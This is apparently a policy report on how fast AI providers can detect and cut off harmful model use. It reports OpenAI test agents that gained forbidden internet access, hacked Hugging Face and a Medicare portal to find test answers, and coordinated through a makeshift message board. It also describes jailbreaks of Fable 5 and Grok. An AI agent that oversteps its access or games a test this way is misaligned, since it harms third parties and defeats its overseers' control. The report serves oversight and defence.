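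The attackers could work much faster than this. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to go from scanning a target to exploring its internal network, with two to ten minutes of human review. Extracting and sorting a database took another two to six hours. A provider that needs days to find all of an attacker's accounts may therefore leave time for many such attacks.

The harm may also have continued after the last ban. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its continuing access to victims' networks to other teams. That access no longer depended on Claude, so closing the accounts couldn't remove it. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

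### When the developer's own agents cause the harm

Two incidents from 2026 provide more precise detection dates. Both involved AI agents that OpenAI was running internally, so they show how long harmful activity can continue when the developer has the weights, the machines and the logs. They don't test how fast a provider can cut off its users, because no customers were using the agents.

In the first, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could write exploits, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it and broke into Hugging Face, the public repository for AI models, to look for answers to the test.

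OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent communicating with other agents through an improvised message board, and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the exploit-writing test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on July 7.

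The agents reached the internet again on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert. Responders started shutting down the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. This was nine days after the attack began and twelve days after the agents regained internet access.

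OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19 because of what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems, but it didn't directly detect the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer to discover its part in the attack. It also had trouble finding every version of the research model. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but they later identified another version, which they shut down on July 29.

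The delay happened even though the tool had raised an alert on June 27, more than two weeks before the attack ended. People looked into the alert but misjudged how serious it was. A provider with good logs and fast switches can still lose weeks if the staff who see an alert don't understand it or don't stop the activity.

Hugging Face, the victim, reacted sooner than OpenAI, the developer. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

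OpenAI itself supplied most of the dates for its response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events from July 7 to 13. That period ends six days before the alert that led OpenAI to act.

OpenAI may monitor its customers better than this case suggests. The company later ran its products' automated review system on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is some evidence that detection at the gateway could be faster, though OpenAI already knew about the incident when it ran the test.

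The second incident went unnoticed for longer. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

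OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI discovered it through a review begun after the attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, OpenAI might have discovered the Medicare incident even later.

OpenAI could review billions of agent runs because it held the records centrally, but the evidence sat there for weeks before it looked. The developer of a model that strangers run on their own machines could not have searched those runs at all, and a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have searched too late. The 54-day delay is also close to the slower version of the worked example, in which central access removed less than a quarter of the exposure.

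After documenting the breach, OpenAI took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Its email of September 10 went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw in the portal on September 15, 88 days after the agent had used it. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

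*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes some new rules that set deadlines for this kind of notification. California gives developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the European Union's voluntary code of practice allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Medicare breach may not have been serious enough to fall under either rule. A deadline of a few days could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the 54 days before the discovery, when OpenAI didn't yet know it had anything to report.

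## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users within five hours of receiving a government order. The government lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic trained a new classifier. Because Fable 5 was a commercial product, the case shows how quickly a provider can cut off its customers. It is weaker evidence that cutting off access centrally can end a danger, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a danger existed.

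### From release to the government's order

Anthropic released both models on June 9, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

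Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a cloud partner, soon found a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model in a way that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The prompt was reportedly just "fix this code", according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*.

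According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon notified Anthropic, and on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

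Detection therefore took about two days and came from outside Anthropic. Agreeing on what Amazon had found was harder. One official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government then called at 1pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the bypass and removing the models. The Decoder instead reports that the 90 minutes came after the written order. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow.

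The written order, an export-control directive from the Commerce Department, arrived at 5:21pm. It required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model. Export law treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it abroad (a "deemed export"), so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Some lawyers doubt that export law can be used this way.

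The order was formally a user-based restriction that left Americans free to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Some weeks earlier, at the government's request, Anthropic had quickly ended a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan. That was easier because Anthropic knew which customer to block.

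### Timing the cut-off

Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50pm Eastern Time, about three and a half hours after the order arrived. Two third-party copies of the notice, IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026), give the time as 12:50am on June 13. *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch* (tokenmixai, 2026) confirms that this is in Coordinated Universal Time, four hours ahead of Eastern Time. The notice covered Anthropic's website, API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

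Other companies also posted notices. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) copies one from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) and *Netlify incident* (2026) cover two companies that offered Fable 5 inside their own products.

| Eastern Time | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the order | – |
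| 8:50pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26pm | AWS says Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
| About 10pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5, according to Axios | About 4 h 40 min |
| 11:04pm | Notion says it has disabled Fable 5 in its product | 5 h 43 min |
| June 13, 4:25am | Netlify says its customers' requests to Fable 5 are failing | 11 h 4 min |

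These are the times of public notices, so they don't show exactly when the last request got through. The best upper limit on how long the withdrawal took is about four hours and 40 minutes. The engineering work may have taken much less time, because Anthropic's executives were still arguing with officials after they learned that the controls were coming.

The notices also show how the cut-off spread beyond Anthropic's own services. AWS, which hosted the models itself, posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's. Companies further down the chain didn't need to act for the cut-off to take effect. Netlify forwards its customers' requests to models, and requests to Fable 5 failed whether or not Netlify had removed it from its service. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding products the same day. Anthropic's other models remained available, and Notion switched its customers'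 custom agents from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8.

Switching Fable 5 off faster after the written order would have made little difference to how long people could use it. It was available for at least 70 hours before 10pm on June 12, even if Anthropic released it in the last minute of June 9. Less than five of those hours came after the order. The government had called at 1pm, four hours and 21 minutes before the order, so this part of the argument took about as long as the withdrawal.

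### Eighteen days to an agreed return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. By Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that would also include a shared framework for judging future jailbreaks.

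Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On June 26, the government approved its return for a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back soon afterwards.

The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

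Anthropic hasn't said when the classifier was ready. During the 18 days, it was also reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government and negotiating the terms of the return, so 18 days is an upper limit on the engineering time. The rapid-response experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest that a provider can retrain a classifier from a single known jailbreak, so the negotiations may well have taken longer than the training.

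The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Within days of the model's return, some users complained that it restricted coding tasks more than before and refused basic biology questions. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding requests would go to Opus 4.8 and said it would try to reduce false alarms over the following weeks.

Requests blocked by the new classifier go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, that model could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and write the same exploit code. A user who triggers the classifier might therefore get much the same answer from the older model, unless its own safeguards intervene. The block would still be useful if the same technique could have got something more dangerous out of Fable 5.

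### How serious the bypass was

The government had some reason to worry. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep these abilities from the public, and someone who finds one way around them may be able to find others, or extend the first to harder tasks. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they were below Mythos' level.

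Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says the Commerce Department issued its directive when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic's first position was that the issue wasn't real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve it. Both sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right. But Anthropic left the model running until the order arrived, which is consistent with its view that the finding was minor.

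Anthropic argued that Amazon had found nothing dangerous. On June 12, it said it had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. After more testing, the company said on June 30 that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

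If these results are right, they are strong evidence that the particular answers Amazon obtained gave attackers very little they couldn't get elsewhere. People could already run Kimi K2.7 on their own machines, and an order to Anthropic couldn't stop them. But the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the technique itself was, because weaker models may match Fable 5 on easy vulnerabilities and still fall far behind on hard ones. Someone would have to try the technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find to learn whether it gave access to Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic says it exposed no such abilities, but the company's announcement doesn't describe this kind of test.

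Anthropic also describes what the technique unlocked as routine defensive work, within its classifiers' safety margin. That seems accurate for finding simple flaws in code, but less so for the exploit, because the classifiers are meant to block exploit writing. At least one of Fable 5's answers therefore seems to be of a kind the classifiers were meant to block, even if weaker models could have written the same code.

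Few of these claims have been independently checked. Amazon said it doesn't share the details of its discussions with governments, so much of what outsiders know about its report comes from Anthropic. The comparison with weaker models and the 99% figure both rest on Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be important coming directly from CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the order, but here it is Anthropic's account. No published test supports the government's claim that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

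Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, was the closest thing to an outside reviewer. She read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what ordinary defenders would ask. She called the government's response out of line with the research. Her review supports Anthropic, but Anthropic had asked her for it, and she did not rerun the experiment. Techzine also judged the bypass minor, but admitted it knew very little about the specifics.

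In July, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested the redeployed Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. The same search found 249 universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results support Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's safeguards are unusually strong, but they provide little evidence about a narrow jailbreak like Amazon's, or about how often the new classifier blocks that jailbreak.

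### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The dispute was hard to settle partly because industry and government had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

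The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level output or greatly speed up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or types of attack for which the technique works. It is zero if the technique works on only one vulnerability.
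- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. Public techniques get the full score, while one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential gets zero.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which raters may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous answer, if the company has no quick way to mitigate the jailbreak, or if attackers could combine it with other known jailbreaks. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

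Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two examples from opposite ends of Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack as CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, taken from tutorials, as CJS-0.

A jailbreak's rating can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a model finds it today, the gain is zero, because every scanner already detects it.

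Under this scale, Amazon's bypass would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, however easily people could find and use the technique. If the government was right that the bypass unlocked capabilities unavailable elsewhere, the other three scores would also count, and a prompt as simple as "fix this code" would probably score high on ease of weaponization. The scale shows what the two sides needed to test, but not who should run the tests. Anthropic drew up the scale after a dispute in which its main defence was that the bypass added no capability, so outsiders have good reason to want someone else to do the scoring.

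CNAS, which published its proposals while Fable 5 was still offline, would give that job to the government. It recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) set up a standing process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on models from across the industry and assess the risk. The two agencies would also meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. In June, such a process could have rerun Amazon's technique and Anthropic's comparison.

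CNAS also proposes four axes. "Universality" is how broadly the jailbreak works, from a single prompt to many prompts across several domains. "Depth" is whether it works in one exchange, in a longer conversation or during extended work by an agent. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting content or behaviour is and whether people could already get it elsewhere. "Diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Anthropic's scale has no direct counterpart to depth, even though a jailbreak that keeps working while an agent carries out a long attack is probably much more useful than one that yields a single answer.

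Both proposals link the speed of response to severity, but neither gives a timetable for each level. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The promise doesn't cover the time that confirmation takes, which was the disputed part of the Fable 5 case. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which could shorten the wait before anyone assesses a finding.

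CNAS calls for a stronger and faster response as the risk rises. It lists these options, from mildest to most severe: patching the jailbreak, changing the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off the public. The government could also help likely targets improve their defences. In June, the Commerce Department in effect went straight to cutting off the public. Verified access might have been a workable compromise, but Anthropic would have needed an identity check in place before the crisis began.

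Anthropic has since opened a programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform through which researchers report security flaws. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) reports that the company uses its CJS scale to measure the impact of submissions, and that OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT didn't yet cover jailbreaks.

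Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a similar framework in November 2026. The table matches the framework's components with the axes of the two earlier proposals.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
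| How many tasks it works for | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| How easily it becomes an attack | Ease of weaponization | Partly diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| How easily people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
| Whether it works in long conversations or agent tasks | – | Depth | – |

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the Forum's version scores each component from zero to three. The first two components in the table measure severity and the other two measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model can carry out attacks about as well as a model without safeguards.

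Capability gain also sets a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. This addresses a weakness of simply adding the scores, which could give a high total to a jailbreak that offers attackers little but is public and easy to use. The baseline still moves as other models improve. A company should handle a jailbreak that scores zero through its usual policies and security practices rather than ignore it. The Forum invited comments until December 21 and advised companies not to rely on the framework in the meantime.

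## What slows or weakens a mitigation at the gateway

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a classifier trained to recognise one known technique. An attacker who finds that technique blocked can reword the request, try another technique, or look for a route to the model that the block doesn't cover. Central access therefore ends a danger early only if every route passes through the gateway and the mitigation holds (the first and fourth premises of the claim). Even a provider that can stop the misuse may leave the feature running.

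### Variants of a blocked technique

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that researchers consistently find ways around the safeguards of even the most advanced models. One recent universal jailbreak got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Attackers can also simply keep trying. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. Success rates had been falling, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

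$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.5$$

which makes *p* about 6.7%. With 50 attempts, the attacker would succeed about 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some requests are much harder to get through than others. The figures also cover only models released up to July 2025. Still, a low success rate per attempt may not be much protection against someone who can try all day.

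The usual reply is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that an attack has to get past all of them. Suppose the model's own training, a classifier on requests and a classifier on answers each miss one attack in five. An attacker who faces only one safeguard needs five attempts on average. With all three, the average rises to 1/0.2³, or 125 attempts, if their misses are independent. The true number is probably lower, since a disguise that gets past one safeguard may well get past the next. Failed attempts also leave entries in the provider's logs, so an attacker who needs many is easier to notice and ban.

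There is some evidence that good safeguards make attacks harder. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, and testers found only one serious weakness in Anthropic's newer classifiers. Neither result isolates the effect of layering, but both suggest that an attacker without much time or skill will often fail, though a well-funded group that can work on the problem for months may still succeed.

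A variant also works only until the provider fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google has argued that such fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The rapid-response experiments had the same result.

Reporting a jailbreak to someone who will act on it may be harder than fixing it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and most of their programmes bind researchers to secrecy. Developers also set their own timelines for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. A researcher who finds a jailbreak variant may therefore have no safe way to report it, even though attackers who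 find it can use it immediately.

### Wider blocks and honest users

A provider can try to catch variants in advance by lowering the classifier's threshold. But harmful requests are rare, so most of the extra requests it blocks will be harmless.

Suppose a hosted model receives 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them, or one in 10,000, seek an exploit for a real attack. These numbers and the error rates below are invented. Let *b* be the share of all requests that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks, and *q* the share of honest requests that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked requests that really are harmful is then

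$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + q\,(1-b)}$$

Lowering the classifier's threshold from its original setting increases the share of harmful requests it blocks from 95% to 99%, but also increases the share of legitimate requests it blocks from 0.5% to 2%.

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked, out of 1,000 | Honest requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 950 | About 50,000 | 1.9% |
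| Lower threshold | 990 | About 200,000 | 0.5% |
| Original threshold after a first check | 931 | About 2,500 | 27% |

Lowering the threshold blocks 40 more harmful requests and about 150,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 3,750 legitimate requests for each additional harmful one. A provider might accept this to keep someone from building a nerve agent, but probably not to prevent the discovery of a simple bug.

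The last row shows a way to reduce the trade-off. A first check that takes little compute forwards 98% of harmful requests and 5% of honest ones to the original classifier, and the system blocks only requests that both flag. This avoids blocking 95% of the honest users whom the classifier alone would have blocked, and lets through only 19 more harmful requests. Anthropic's newer classifiers use a similar sequence. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both will probably flag a professional tester's request for an exploit.

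Defence in depth, where any one safeguard can block a request, lets fewer attacks through but raises more false alarms. Requiring two checks to agree has the opposite effect. To reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, a provider needs better classifiers or better knowledge of who its users are.

False alarms also wear out the people who review them. At the original threshold, staff would read about 54 alerts to find one real attack. O'Brien and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue", in which staff start to assume that each alert is probably false. They recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering an answer, and a high one for severe responses, such as a shutdown. A mild response also does less harm when the alert is false. For example, a programmer whose harmless request goes to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 can still work.

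### Several routes to the same model

A block at one gateway doesn't affect requests that reach the model through another. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers record which organisations have access to each model, how they access it, whether they hold the weights and where the model runs. They also recommend requiring partners that hold the weights to apply the developer's corrections.

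Whether a developer can withdraw a model on its own depends largely on whether another company hosts the model or only resells access to it. To withdraw Fable 5, Anthropic needed the cooperation of AWS, which hosted the model, but not of Netlify, which only forwarded requests.

Some customers pin a model version by naming it in their software. A new classifier still covers them if the provider puts it in front of all versions, but a retrained model doesn't reach them until the provider withdraws or redirects the old version. That can break software that customers have tested only with the old version. Providers can give long notice of an ordinary retirement, but in an emergency they need the right to act at once.

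Attackers can use stolen credentials or new accounts to get around restrictions on particular users, but not a shutdown or a classifier that covers every account.

### Output that users already have

The provider can't take back a working exploit or a pathogen design once the gateway has sent it to someone. O'Brien and colleagues think some output filters should act automatically, since the damage may be done before a person at the company has reviewed the answer.

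Automatic responses are also useful when software acts on a model's output without waiting for a person. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Financial markets use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, and a provider could use a similar mechanism to suspend a model's tools.

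A provider may still be able to make output it has already delivered less useful. If the output is a software exploit and the provider's logs contain it, the provider can notify the maker of the vulnerable software, who can release a patch. But the exploit will keep working on each machine until the patch is installed, and waiting for many separate owners to do that is the slow process that central access was supposed to avoid. There is no equivalent fix for a pathogen design or for a humiliating picture that thousands of people have already seen.

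### Grok's image editor

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an Elon Musk company since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. In late 2025, people could use it by tagging the @Grok account on the social network X, through a chat window inside X ("Grok on X"), or through a separate app and website. Just before Christmas, xAI added a button that let users edit images on X, including other people's photos. Within days, users were making sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, mostly women and in some cases children. Some users got past the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

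The dates below come from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which relies partly on what xAI and X Corp., the operator of X, told investigators.

| Date | Event | Days since the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| December 23–24, 2025 | xAI adds the editing button | – |
| December 28 | The companies learn of the images, and X Corp. starts its crisis protocol | 0 |
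| January 8, 2026 | xAI blocks sexualised images of identifiable people through the @Grok account, and limits that account's image generation to paying X subscribers | 11 |
| January 14 | xAI extends the block to Grok on X and to the separate app and website | 17 |

In *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people*, Thubron (2026) describes the first restriction as narrower than xAI's account suggests. It stopped free users from editing images by replying publicly to Grok, but people could still edit images through X's website and app, and the separate Grok app hadn't changed. The companies ran all three routes themselves, yet they took another six days to extend the block from public replies to the other two.

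Users made many sexualised images during the delay. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. Another estimate is 1.8 million, and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the exact number. Both estimates begin the day after the companies say they started investigating, so xAI could have prevented most of these images by switching off Grok's image tools on December 28.

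The restrictions had some effect. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, analysed over 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1, and more than half showed people in minimal clothing. By January 13–14, the share in its sample was close to 10%. X Corp. said its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but the commissioner noted it was unclear what total had halved. xAI provided no figures for the separate app and website.

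Independent tests found that the block was easy to get past. NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* reports an experiment in which nine Reuters journalists asked Grok to make sexualised or humiliating versions of clothed photos of themselves and each other. They told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests on January 14–16 and with 29 of 43 on January 27–28. Some requests in the first round may have come before the block reached every route, but the second round came about two weeks later. The drop from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement, since a difference at least that large would appear about one time in ten if nothing had changed.

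Reuters also tried the same or nearly the same requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all refused. This suggests xAI could have built a much better block with existing methods. Thubron reports that in the UK, where X had said it would block sexualised edits of real women, The Verge could still produce them, often just by rephrasing the request.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website in June. Guides to bypassing the restrictions were also circulating publicly. By October, Grok refused at least one of the most direct requests. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a Guardian test in which Grok declined to remove a woman's dress from a picture, but then offered a "less explicit version" that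 might turn the dress into underwear. The woman was AI-generated, and one short test can't establish how well the block works in general.

The Canadian commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, recommended that the companies suspend the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. In Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, he argued that a pause would give them a reason to fix the problem quickly. The companies replied that a suspension wasn't warranted because they had added safeguards, such as better detection of requests to remove clothing. Dufresne could do little about the refusal because, as he said in IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, his office lacked the means to enforce the law effectively.

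In November, Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia accuses them of removing standard safeguards to attract users. Virginia's lawsuit claims that restricting image generation to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable", and that the companies did not promptly fix jailbreaks that users were trading openly. The company says it tests and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has also sued users whom it accuses of making sexualised images.

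Poor planning could explain part of the failure without any such motive. In a privacy assessment, xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk. It limited how much people could do without logging in, so that abusers would need accounts that it could ban. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that xAI hadn't considered that many users might make such images. A company can ban a few abusers one by one, but it has to restrict a feature if thousands of people are misusing it.

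The company also seems to have ignored an earlier warning about a different danger. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with evidence that Grok had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say he received only an automated reply.

The Grok affair is strong evidence that a provider with central control may not use it well. It is weaker evidence against central control itself, because even xAI's late and incomplete block reduced the number of images for all users at once. No company could have done this for copies of a model on users' own machines. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

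### When customers depend on the model

A provider that restricts a popular model loses money even if the restriction is justified. O'Brien and colleagues expect it to lose revenue during the outage and perhaps lose customers for good. They also expect its reputation to suffer if products built on the model stop working. A less cautious competitor can profit by keeping a similar model available. The provider takes these losses immediately but may never be able to prove that it prevented an attack.

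Legal risk can discourage a provider from addressing a harmful capability or give it a reason to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that developers may avoid documenting a risk because the record could later support a negligence suit against them. But a provider that doesn't act can also face large claims. Clubic reports that, in a filing for its stock market listing, xAI's parent company SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

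Companies can make a shutdown less disruptive by preparing substitutes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that safety-critical customers arrange to fall back on an earlier model, software without AI, or human staff, and that contracts require such plans. Notion's switch to Opus 4.8 in June was a fallback of this kind. However, a substitute with a smaller context window would reject long prompts that the original could handle. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that some customers will neglect their backups even if contracts require them, and that relying less on AI may be safer for some uses.

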